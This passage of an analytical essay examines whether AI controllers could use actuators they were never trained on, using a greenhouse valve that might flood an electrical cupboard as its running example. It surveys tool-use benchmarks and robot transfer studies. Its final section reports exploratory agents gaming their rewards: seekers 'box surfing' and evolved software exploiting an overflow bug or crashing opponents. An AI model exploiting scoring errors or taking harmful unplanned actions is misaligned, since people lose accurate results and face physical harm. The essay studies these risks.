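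Larger policies have kept the fixed output layer in a modified form. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) is a single Algorithm Distillation model trained across several domains, but it did poorly on many unfamiliar tasks. Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), has 928 million parameters and was trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings. Tasks are grouped by the form of their observations and actions, and each group has its own input and output networks around a shared core.

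The researchers tested the frozen model on 46 unseen tasks from the same ten domains. On the unseen tasks in SinerGym, a simulator of building energy use, the model reached 92% of a skilled demonstrator's score when given a record of the demonstrator's behaviour, with random behaviour scored as 0%. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well when it started with an empty record and had to rely on its own experience. A model like this could probably control an unfamiliar building if the controls had the same form as those of a building in its training.

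Polubarov and colleagues' model could not take over a building with an extra valve unless some existing group already had outputs of that form. They call designing models that work with any number of inputs and outputs an open problem, and they note that it keeps current models out of entirely new domains. They also say their model is better at exploiting what its record shows than at exploring. A policy of this type would need both a more flexible action format and more exploration before it could learn to use a new actuator. *VLRLA* (2026), which aims to let a robot policy with fixed weights improve from its own history, also fixes in advance how many numbers make up each action.

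Others have moved towards generality by changing what the network learns before it is frozen. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a model trained on a vast number of artificial tasks with randomised rules, which then adapts to a new task through its record alone. ICR-RL instead uses an off-the-shelf model that predicts numbers from examples and has never been trained on reinforcement learning. If such general-purpose predictors become good enough, designers will not need to prepare a policy specifically for new actions. Language models may already need no such preparation, since they can receive a new tool as a line of text.

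It is less clear how far in-context learning generalises beyond the tasks used in training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early policies of this kind generalised poorly to tasks unlike those they had seen. One hypothesis is that they identified the training task most similar to the new one and acted as they would in that task. If so, a frozen policy would treat a new actuator as the most similar one it already knew, and in a building full of heaters it might treat a valve as another heater. More recent policies generalise better, and the survey lists the reason as an open question.

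In-context learning also takes time. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a robot that chooses which point on a map to visit next. Its designers had planned to use in-context reinforcement learning so that the robot could try unfamiliar actions and observe their effects. They dropped the plan because every move changes the set of available points, leaving the robot no time to experiment. A valve bolted to a greenhouse roof stays the same for years, so this obstacle would not protect the cupboard.

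## Whether language models can use tools they have never seen

A language model can accept a new tool without retraining, because the list of available tools is part of the text it reads. Nobody has to record the tool's effects in advance or assign it a code. The model also starts with more relevant knowledge than a policy trained on grids or physics puzzles, since its training text describes valves, water and electrical faults. How well it uses an unfamiliar tool depends on how much of that knowledge applies and on what the tool's description contains.

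### How a tool call works

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as t = {n, d, p, e}, where n is the name, d is the documentation, p is the parameters a call has to supply, and e is the program that runs. The first three are text, and software around the model places them in its context for every tool, along with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which is a name and some arguments in an agreed format. The software runs e with those arguments, adds the result to the context as text, and lets the model continue.

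The model's input never includes e. In the greenhouse, n might be "irrigation_valve", d "opens the valve" and p a number of minutes, while e is a relay, a pipe and a supply of water. The model can predict what e does only from n, d and p, from the results of earlier calls, or from pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text.

The model chooses a tool by writing its name, so its options are the names on the list. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) express the choice as one probability for each listed tool and one for answering without a call. The list can have any length, as in the design of Jain and colleagues.

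If the engineer lists the valve as "output_5" with no documentation, the model learns only that a fifth output exists. If she renames it "irrigation_valve", the model can infer before any trial that the output releases water, that evaporating water cools the air, and that water damages electrical equipment. It can infer this from the name because pretraining has connected those words to descriptions of what water does.

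A model can't tell from the name that the pipe runs past the electrical cupboard, and no training text contains that fact. So it could know that floods are a danger in greenhouses generally and still not expect this one, unless the engineer mentions the cupboard or a sensor reports on it.

### Renamed commands in 2023

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether documentation alone is enough for a model to use an unfamiliar tool. They took 200 commands for Google's cloud services and renamed them so that no model could have seen them in training. For example, "gcloud compute create" became "llmvm compute make". Each of the 50 test questions asked the model to set up a cloud service using at least two commands. Because the documentation for all 200 commands was too long for the models of the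 time, a simple word search picked out the most relevant pages.

The scores below are F1 scores for the commands that each model wrote.

| Model | No help | Best worked examples | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

Worked examples helped little because they covered only some of the commands. In one case, a model with examples but no documentation wrote "-P" to set a port, which is correct for a familiar Linux command but wrong for the new one. It guessed from the closest command it knew, much as the greenhouse planner extrapolated from its heaters. Adding worked examples to the documentation did not improve gpt-3.5-turbo's score. Performance improved with longer documentation up to about 600 words, then fell.

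Documentation mattered less when the tools were easier to guess. On a set of science questions with seven tools, including a search engine, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 78.25 without documentation and 79.91 with it. On a task that involved combining 20 image-processing modules, the scores were 0 without documentation and 63.4 with it.

The renaming hid the commands, but a model that read the manual for "llmvm compute make" already knew what a virtual machine was and why somebody would want one. The experiment therefore shows that models can match new names to concepts they already have, which is also what the valve requires, but not that they can learn a tool for which they have no concept.

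### Benchmarks of real tools

Later tests use real services in much larger numbers. Many of these tests rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets the software around a model connect to a server, list the tools it offers with their descriptions and parameters, and call them. Connecting a new server adds actuators without training. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) reports that there are over 10,000 MCP servers.

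*LiveMCPBench* gave models everyday tasks and made them search a large collection of servers for suitable tools. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had experts write requests that name no tool or server. Each request came with 6 to 37 tools but needed only 2 to 8. An answer passed if it contained at least three quarters of the expected facts, with half credit for partly correct facts. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) scored only whether a model's calls produced the right effects, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

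| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Models | Success rate | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveMCPBench* | 70 | 527 | 95 | 12 | 79% for the best, 30–50% for most | Failing to find the right tool (nearly half) |
| Bandi and colleagues | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | 20 | 40–82% | Errors outside the tool calls, such as stopping early or combining results wrongly (63%) |
| Kamiński and colleagues | 121 | 1,168 | 750 | 24 | 7–51% | Long chains of dependent calls |

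The success rates are not comparable across rows because the scoring differs so much. Kamiński and colleagues' strict rule lowers scores, and so does their use of recorded results, since a valid call returns an error if its result was never recorded. Even so, 31% of their tasks were not solved by any model. *MCP-Bench* (2025), with 250 tools, found that models were similarly weak at making long plans, chaining dependent calls and choosing among distracting tools. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tested personal applications such as email and social media, no model's success rate exceeded 50%. Email was the easiest for most models, and editing long documents was the hardest.

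Most of these failures would not protect the cupboard. In Kamiński and colleagues' study, success fell from 39% on chains of one or two calls to 13% on chains of five or more, but opening a valve takes one call. Success also fell by 16 to 23 points when the necessary tools were mixed into the full catalogue of 1,168, but the greenhouse has only five outputs. In the study by Bandi and colleagues, the best model, Muse Spark, failed 17.8% of tasks. Choosing the wrong tool was the main cause in 8.9% of its diagnosed failures, or about 1.6% of all tasks.

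Repeated attempts also show that the failures are not random. The strongest models in Kamiński and colleagues' study scored 7 to 8 points lower when they had to pass all three attempts instead of one. If a model had an independent 58% chance of success on every attempt, it would pass all three on only about 20% of tasks, but the best model did so on 51%. On most tasks, a given model must therefore either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

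A model may score well on these benchmarks without learning anything from the descriptions, because the servers connect to well-known services such as GitHub, Slack and Notion, which pretraining probably covered extensively. *Hell or High Water* (2025), a benchmark of how agents recover from failures, gives its tools and arguments uninformative names so that agents have to consult the documentation instead of relying on code they saw in pretraining.

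### Removing the names or the documentation

Researchers have separated the two sources of knowledge by removing one and keeping the other. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, removed the documentation from 551 working web tools but kept the names of the tools and their parameters. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, kept the descriptions but replaced the action names, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) also kept the descriptions but added small spelling errors to the names. Hallinan and colleagues used anonymous names and removed part of the documentation.

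| Study | What changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Documentation removed, names kept | GPT-4o | 64.9% | 62.4% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Documentation removed, names kept | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 56.9% |
| *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* | Names misspelt, descriptions kept | Llama3.1-8B | 58.1% | 37.1% |
| Gu and colleagues, online shopping | Names replaced by symbols, descriptions kept | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
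| Gu and colleagues, online shopping | Names replaced by symbols, descriptions kept | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 1.25 |
| Gu and colleagues, online shopping | Names replaced by symbols, descriptions kept | AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 3.08 |
| Hallinan and colleagues | Names anonymous, parameters removed, descriptions kept | GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The studies measure different things, so only the change within each row is informative. The first two rows show how much a model can infer from names alone. GPT-4o scored 2.5 points lower without any descriptions, presumably because a parameter called "city" in a tool called "get_weather" needs little explanation. Withholding the documentation for the greenhouse's "irrigation_valve" would likewise do little to stop a model as capable as GPT-4o from using it.

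Results are less consistent when tool names are replaced. Across the 16 environments that Gu and colleagues tested, most general-purpose models performed about as well as before, so they could work from the descriptions. GPT-5-mini was an exception, as its performance collapsed on the shopping task. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each function's name with "func" and a number, and found only a slight drop in performance on one dataset but severe failures on two others.

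### Why training can tie a model to familiar names

AgentLM-14B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 even when the new names were synonyms. It had been trained further, or fine-tuned, on recordings of a stronger model acting in the same environments. Gu and colleagues found that agents trained this way sometimes keep trying the old names even though they have been given the new ones. Several other models that they fine-tuned themselves also lost much of what they had gained when the names changed, but often still did better than before fine-tuning.

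Tajdini and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. As long as the tools and their names never change, a policy that reads the descriptions and a policy that recognises familiar names make the same calls and get the same reward, so training does not favour the one that reads. In their tests, unfamiliar changes to the tool list cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%.

A fine-tuned language model can therefore behave somewhat like the greenhouse network with its fixed outputs. It might keep calling "set_heater" on a hot afternoon and ignore the new valve. It might also keep calling "set_heater" after an engineer reuses that name for the valve and updates only the description.

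This kind of ignorance offers little protection, because developers want to remove it. The method of Tajdini and colleagues replaces every name with a neutral label such as "function_01", then shows the model each task a second time with the tools relabelled and reordered, alongside decoys whose descriptions mark them as worse. A penalty discourages the model from choosing differently in the two versions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

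D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)),

where q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a in the first version and p(a) the probability of choosing the same tool in the second. If a model chose the valve over the heater with probability 0.9 in one list and 0.5 in the other, the penalty would be about 0.51. If both probabilities were 0.9, it would be 0. The method won back 10.5 of the nearly 25 percentage points of accuracy that the unfamiliar changes had cost, without reducing performance on the original tools, in models with only three or four billion parameters. Developers adopt such methods to make agents more reliable, but the same training makes a model readier to use an actuator it has never seen.

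### Trying tools that lack a description

In the last row of the table, GPT-5 had a description of each tool but no information about its parameters. It called the tools repeatedly without arguments and scored 0. Hallinan and colleagues then let it learn from its own attempts. After each attempt, a second model read the record of calls and replies and rewrote the documentation for the next attempt. Neither model saw the correct answer, and no weights changed. GPT-5's score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with full documentation. When the tools had anonymous names and no documentation, it reached 0.80 after an average of fewer than four rounds.

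Those tools were simple functions, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, and a wrong call returned an informative error. Chess tools were harder to learn. Four tools each took a board position and played a move. Each was built for a different phase of the game, but GPT-5 was not told which. It chose the best tool 23.5% of the time, about the same as chance. After it practised and the documentation was rewritten, it chose the best tool 40.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% with accurate documentation. When the tools differed in playing strength instead, practice raised the figure only from 24.9% to 29.1%, compared with 100% with accurate documentation.

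The models thus learned the format of a call quickly by trial and error, but were much slower to learn differences that appeared only during a game. A greenhouse model would soon discover that a call to the valve must include a number of minutes, because a call without one fails. It would take longer to discover the flood if the only reply is that the valve opened for ten minutes and no message mentions the cupboard.

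Developers could try to discourage such trials, but an agent that tested the valve less often would be safer around the cupboard and would do its job less well. *Toolcompass* (2026) compared two training methods by testing agents on phone-style applications they had not seen in training. One method greatly reduced the number of tool calls, but its agents also completed fewer tasks. According to *Toolcompass*, trials may be essential for an unfamiliar tool, because an agent has to learn the tool's behaviour from the replies.

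### Wrong and outdated information

A model that relies on a tool's description will also act on errors in it. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) altered tool documentation and found that a wrong parameter type misled models about what to supply. When the documentation omitted a required parameter, some models concluded after several failed calls that the task could not be done. In the greenhouse, a wrong parameter type could cause a flood, and a missing parameter would leave the valve shut.

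*Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents whose experience of a tool has gone out of date. For example, January is month 1 in one version of a tool and month 0 in the other. In another case, a calendar event's duration is in minutes in one version and seconds in the other. The documentation is the same for both versions and gives only a type or a vague phrase, so agents can't learn the difference by reading it. With out-of-date experience, a GLM model scored 0.62 and a Muse model 0.30. When the tool's reply to each change included what it had stored, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.57.

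Suppose a greenhouse model has used a valve that takes its opening time in seconds, and an engineer replaces it with one that takes minutes. The documentation says only "length of opening". To get ten minutes of water, the model sends 600, and the new valve stays open for ten hours. If the valve returned the message "open for 600 minutes", the model would have a chance to close it. The accident would happen because the model was too confident in what it already knew. A model with no experience of valves would have had to guess the unit.

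Tool documentation is often incomplete. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 datasets into 17 kinds of information. Every dataset gave each tool's name and a description of what it does, but only two datasets gave conditions or restrictions on its use. None of the 17 kinds is a list of side effects. Kamiński and colleagues cite a separate count in which 97% of MCP tool descriptions had at least one flaw.

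When Lu and colleagues added restrictions on use to the documentation of a set of office tools, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 0.75 to 11.25 points, depending on the kind of task. Adding or removing one kind of information changed success rates by 6.34 points on average, but the same change often helped one model and hurt another. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a description that made one model careful with the valve will also make its replacement careful.

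### Whether a pretrained controller can be narrow

A company might call a language model that runs a greenhouse narrow because its only job is to choose heater levels. That describes its task and actions, but its knowledge is as broad as its training text unless someone deliberately removed part of it. In the earlier test that added knowledge and actions separately, such a controller is like the planner that already had an entry for water and lacked only a valve to wet the cupboard.

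Models often fail with real tools in benchmarks, but a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In the study by Bandi and colleagues, 40.1% of the failures of o3 Pro, a model known for its reasoning, involved no tool call at all. A different prompt or further training might change that. The models in these studies are also older than the best ones now available, so current systems would probably score higher.

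The evidence is limited to software tools, whose inputs and outputs are text or can be turned into text, so it may not apply to motor commands. Most of the tools did ordinary things, such as searching, converting and sending messages. Few experiments have given a model a tool whose purpose it had no concept for, and *OpaqueToolsBench* suggests that learning to use such a tool from its outputs could be slow.

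For the valve, though, the evidence is fairly direct. A capable model could probably use it without training or a demonstration, and often with no description beyond its name. An engineer can check this before connecting any water by showing the model the proposed entry and asking what would happen if it opened the valve for ten minutes. If the answer mentions cooling but not the cupboard, she can add a sentence about where the pipe runs. The model could then foresee the flood, but whether it kept the valve shut would depend on its instructions and training giving it a reason to.

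## Whether knowledge from the web carries over to a new robot body

A language model can open a motorised valve by writing one line of text, which triggers a relay. If the greenhouse pipe has a hand wheel instead, and the engineer mounts a robot arm beside it, some part of the system has to work out where to put the hand, how to grip the rim and how far to turn it. A model trained on web pages has probably read a lot about valves but nothing about the commands that move this particular arm.

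A model trained on web data could learn what objects are and what a task requires without learning how an arm responds to a command. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much web knowledge helps a robot, and whether recordings of one robot's movements help another.

### How a model of images and text moves an arm

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it further on recordings of robots, so that it takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and produces the robot's next movement.

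One way to carry knowledge from the web over to a robot is to treat the robot's movements as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes each movement of a Google robot with eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one that ends the task. It splits the range of each number except the last into 256 equal steps and makes each step a word the model can output. If forward movement ran from −10 to +10 cm, one step would be about 0.8 mm.

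Other developers add a separate module for movement. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with a large model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot's computer. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, attached a module with 860 million parameters to a vision-language model with four billion (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

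Their module uses a method called flow matching. For each recorded movement a, training draws random noise z and mixes the two:

x_τ = (1 − τ)z + τa,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The module learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the movement. If the recorded movement is 5 cm and the noise is −1 cm, the halfway point is 2 cm and the direction is +6. In use, the module starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions to a movement. π0.7 takes five such steps to produce its next 50 commands.

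### What RT-2 gained from web data

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on web data and on demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. They compared it with RT-1, an earlier model that learned from the same demonstrations without starting from a vision-language model, and ran about 6,000 trials in all. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column covers instructions that a model could not have learned from the robot data, such as moving a can to the person with glasses.

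| Model | Familiar tasks | New objects, easy | New objects, hard | Instructions needing web knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 | 43 | 17 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91 | 70 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93 | 84 | 76 | 40 |

Web training made no difference to familiar tasks, but roughly doubled success with new objects. A five-billion-parameter version that Brohan and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 9% success across new objects, backgrounds and rooms. The same network reached 44% when it was first trained on web data and some web data was kept in the later training.

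However, Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot learned no new movements from the web data. RT-2 did badly at gripping things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a separate set-up for pushing objects around a table, a smaller version went to the right object and then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana moved unpredictably because the robot had pushed it far from its centre of mass. The model could identify a banana from web images, but its robot data in that set-up covered only a small set of blocks.

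### Sharing recordings between robots

If a model has to learn movement from robot data, it matters whether data from one robot can help train another. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 kinds of robot. They trained models on data from nine robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

The clearest test used the Google robot and skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX. A version of RT-2 trained only on the Google robot's data succeeded 27.3% of the time. Adding data from other robots raised this to 75.8%. Leaving out the WidowX recordings lowered it to 42.8%, so those recordings accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The other robots' data made almost no difference to how well the model handled new objects, backgrounds and rooms (61% with the data, 62% without), probably because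 the model had already gained that ability from web training.

The Google robot had plenty of its own data in training, so the test did not involve a new body. O'Neill and colleagues state that they did not study new robots. A new robot would be hard because each laboratory's data kept its own scale and kind of command, so the same output can move different robots differently. For example, if the model outputs step 192 of 256, three quarters of the way up the range, an arm whose range is −5 to +5 cm moves forward 2.5 cm, and one whose range is −20 to +20 cm moves 10 cm. The model has to identify the arm from the images or be given that information.

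*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, extended this kind of test to three very different robots, the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo. All three supplied training data, and the developers tested each robot on tasks recorded only on another. Models trained on data from a single robot did poorly on these tasks, and the model trained on data from all three did significantly better.

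The benefit depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had a large dataset, and adding the other robots' data did little for it. Adding Motion Transfer, a training method that aligns movements across robots, produced a clearer gain. Apollo had little data and gained most from the other robots' recordings, but Motion Transfer helped it less. The developers suggest that the method works less well when bodies differ greatly.

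π0.7 gives the most striking result on transferring a skill. Ai and colleagues had no recordings of the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm, folding laundry, though they did have data of a pair of UR5e arms doing other things. Most of their folding data came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot. With no further training, the model folded shirts on the UR5e pair with 80% success. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts by remote control on those arms, managed 80.6%.

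π0.7 did some tasks differently on the UR5e than they were done on the smaller robot. Operators of the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arm. In another task, the smaller robot used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in, and π0.7 did the job on the UR5e with a single arm.

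Part of this skill came from a second model, which generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues started this second model from an image generator trained on web data, and the second model significantly improved folding on the UR5e. They call it a world model, but it predicts from an instruction and the current view, without any motor command. It can therefore generate an image of a gripped sleeve without predicting the joint angles needed to grip it, so π0.7 has to supply them.

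Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with people and with their own earlier models, but did not report a comparison with a model trained only on the UR5e. Such a model would presumably have failed, since it would have had no folding data. They say π0.7's success rate is usually 60–80% on new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on familiar tasks. They also acknowledge that they cannot always tell which tasks are new to the model, because their dataset is so large.

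### Arms that the training data did not include

The greenhouse engineer's problem is harder if nobody has recorded data on her arm. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *LAP*. They suspected that vision-language-action models fail on new arms because learning to output abstract movement codes damages what the models learned from the web. Their method instead converts each recorded movement into a sentence, such as "move forward 5 cm", and trains the vision-language part to predict that sentence. A separate module learns the exact movements, and only that module controls the arm when the robot is in use.

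About 85% of the training examples for LAP-3B, a model from Zha and colleagues, came from one robot set-up called DROID. They tested the model on DROID and on three arms outside the training data: a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position, a YAM and a Kinova. Each arm attempted two simple tasks, such as putting an object in a container, 20 times per task. Zha and colleagues also tested several published models, and retrained two of Physical Intelligence's designs on the same data as LAP-3B.

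| Model | DROID arm | New arms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, MolmoAct and π0.5's base version | Failed | No meaningful movement |
| X-VLA | Sometimes approached the object but never lined up the gripper | The same on the new Franka arm; no successes on any |
| π0.5, further trained on DROID | About as good as LAP-3B | No successes |
| π0, retrained | About 15 points below LAP-3B | Overshot, and often gripped the tissue box instead of the tissue |
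| π0.5, retrained | About 15 points below LAP-3B | Moved in roughly the right direction, but too imprecisely to grasp reliably |
| LAP-3B | On a par with the best | Over 50% success on average |

LAP-3B succeeded about twice as often on the new arms as the strongest alternative. The failures of the published models are the best evidence against transfer, but OpenVLA and MolmoAct also failed on DROID, so their failures elsewhere may have little to do with the new arms. The π0.5 model that worked well on DROID is a better test, and it did not complete a single task on the new arms. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.5 had transferred some tasks between robots, but only between robots already in its training data.

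Zha and colleagues, most of whom are at Princeton, ran Physical Intelligence's published models on their own robots. This is the closest any test here comes to an independent check on a developer's claims, though one of the two senior researchers on LAP works at Physical Intelligence and also worked on π0.7. The other success rates, including LAP-3B's, come from the people who built the models. Zha and colleagues have published their code and model weights, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

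Some failures on new arms may be visual, because a robot's gripper fills a large and constant part of the view from a camera on its wrist. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) covers the gripper with a mask drawn from the robot's known geometry, and varies the mask during training so that the model does not come to depend on one shape. The model learned from a dataset with a single two-fingered gripper, and could then use another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand without further training. If hiding the gripper is enough, the model could already produce useful movements for the new hardware, and the unfamiliar image was interfering. Somebody still has to supply the geometry, and presumably decide what "close the gripper" means for five fingers.

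### How many demonstrations a new arm still needs

LAP-3B's zero-shot results cover simple tasks on single arms. For harder tasks, Zha and colleagues trained the model further on demonstrations recorded on the new arms. On the YAM arm, the task was to pick up a roll of tape and hang it on a rack. With 20 demonstrations, LAP-3B reached about 50% on a progress scale, and the alternatives needed roughly 2.5 times as many to match it. A run scores 50% just for gripping the tape, so 20 demonstrations were far from enough to make the arm reliable.

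Other researchers have used less structured data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that predicts video of the near future together with the robot's movements. Its developers trained it on the AgiBot G1 robot, then on 30 minutes of recordings of a YAM arm being operated without set tasks. They report that it could then generalise to new tasks on the YAM. In a separate test, they added 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of other robots, without the motor commands. Performance on unseen tasks improved by over 42% in relative terms, so a success rate of 30% would become about 43%.

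Knowledge of movement can also carry over between robots without web data. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares one walking controller for 12 humanoid robots with 12 specialists, each trained for a single robot. The shared controller earned about 85% of the specialists' reward. After further training on each robot, it earned about 10% more than the specialists, and it reached that level faster than a controller trained from scratch.

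### Knowing what a valve is for without being able to turn it

These results suggest a middle case between a controller that knows nothing about water and one that can open the valve at will. A model might correctly predict that turning the wheel releases water and cools the room, but be unable to predict what a given joint command does to the hand. This is still a knowledge limit. A description was enough to remove it for software tools, but a description of the valve would not remove it here, though demonstrations might.

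RT-2 and X-VLA are examples of the middle case. RT-2 went to the right object but lost control of it, and X-VLA approached objects that it could not grip. A failing model does not always need more data, however. The retrained π0.5 and LAP-3B had the same network design and robot data, and differed only in how training represented movements. LAP-3B succeeded about twice as often, so the data already contained much of what a model needed to drive an unfamiliar arm. If a model fumbles with the wheel, the engineer might need only a better training method, without any data from her robot arm.

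The limit also disappears if another model supplies the motor skill. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* pairs a planning model with an action model, which the planner calls as a tool using ordinary language. A language model that can't control an arm could therefore gain that ability the way it gains access to email, by having a tool added to its list. It would then need to know that the wheel should turn, but not how to move the arm to turn it.

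A poorly controlled arm can still do harm while the limit lasts. Zha and colleagues stopped a trial whenever a robot hit the table, reached the limit of a joint or moved too fast, and they describe the published models' commands on one new arm as neither meaningful nor safe. If an arm overshot the wheel as the retrained π0 overshot the tissue, it could wrench the pipe off the wall and flood the cupboard without opening the valve.

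An unreliable arm can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of turning the wheel and failures changed nothing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. Even a model that failed all 40 of its trials on an arm could have a true success rate of about 7%, which under the same assumptions would give it a slightly better than even chance of opening the valve within ten attempts. A model that fails once may keep failing in the same way, as language models often do with software tools. But a low benchmark score is still weak evidence that the arm won't open the valve over a whole summer.

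## What exploring agents have found in simulators and in physical hardware

An automated search can make millions of attempts without first predicting what any action will do, and such searches have found strategies that nobody planned. In a simulator, a search can exploit only what the simulator contains, including its errors, but on physical equipment it can exploit any physical effect that changes its score, even one that nobody has modelled.

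### Hide-and-seek in a simulated room

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. At each of a game's 240 steps, an agent could push itself in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object, or lock an object so that only its own team could unlock it.

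For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned 1 at every step when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents lost points for straying too far but earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They learned by a model-free method, with a second network that predicted only future reward.

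| Strategy | Team | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | At the start |
| Building shelters from locked boxes | Hiders | After about 25 million games |
| Climbing into shelters by ramp | Seekers | About 75 million games later |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area | Hiders | About 10 million games later |
| Riding on boxes to the shelter | Seekers | After 380 million games in total |
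| Locking every box before building | Hiders | After the seekers began riding boxes |

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, since that seemed to leave the seekers without tools. Instead, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. A person standing on a crate could not do this, but an agent in the simulator can push itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it.

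The seekers needed about 91 billion steps to learn to ride boxes. The greenhouse controller, which acts once a minute, would need more than 170,000 years to take that many steps. The simulator ran far faster, and in the researchers' standard set-up, agents learned to lock the ramps in 34 hours. Training runs that used much smaller batches of experience never reached that stage.

The agents' opponents also mattered. When Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar states instead of for winning, the agents moved boxes a lot if only the boxes' positions counted as new, but much less if the reward covered everything an agent could observe. Curiosity therefore led to tool use mainly when the researchers had already chosen which part of the world mattered.

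### Errors that a search can use

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and copy the best with random changes. The stories show that surprises happen but not how often, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

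In 1997, a researcher evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. Low mechanical stress earned a high score. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, but they applied a force so large that the number overflowed the memory allotted to it and rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress. On a real carrier, the same software would presumably have wrecked the aircraft.

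Errors in a simulator can therefore cause harm outside it. Suppose an engineer trains the greenhouse controller in a simulator where the valve always cools the room by 0.5 °C a minute. The simulator contains no cupboard, so the controller cannot learn to flood one on purpose. But if the sun warms the real pipes and the water barely cools the room, the controller leaves the valve open all afternoon and floods the cupboard.

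In a 1997 university class, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student's program was a neural network trained by evolution, and its output format allowed moves extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move immediately, because the opposing programs then enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and forfeited.

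AlphaGo could not consider this kind of win, because it evaluates moves under the rules of Go. The evolved network had no model of its opponents' memory either, but its score came from matches against actual programs, so a move that crashed an opponent counted as a win even if nothing had predicted the crash.

### A circuit evolved on a chip

Designers who run a search on physical equipment do not need to list the effects that matter. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but he provided none. He also allowed only 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to tell apart signals whose periods were about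 100,000 times longer than its cells' response time.

A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. The score was

(1/10) × |k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts)|,

where i_t is the circuit's output voltage added up over burst t. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. The best circuit passed unchanged to the next generation, and the other 49 came from mixing and mutating the better strings.

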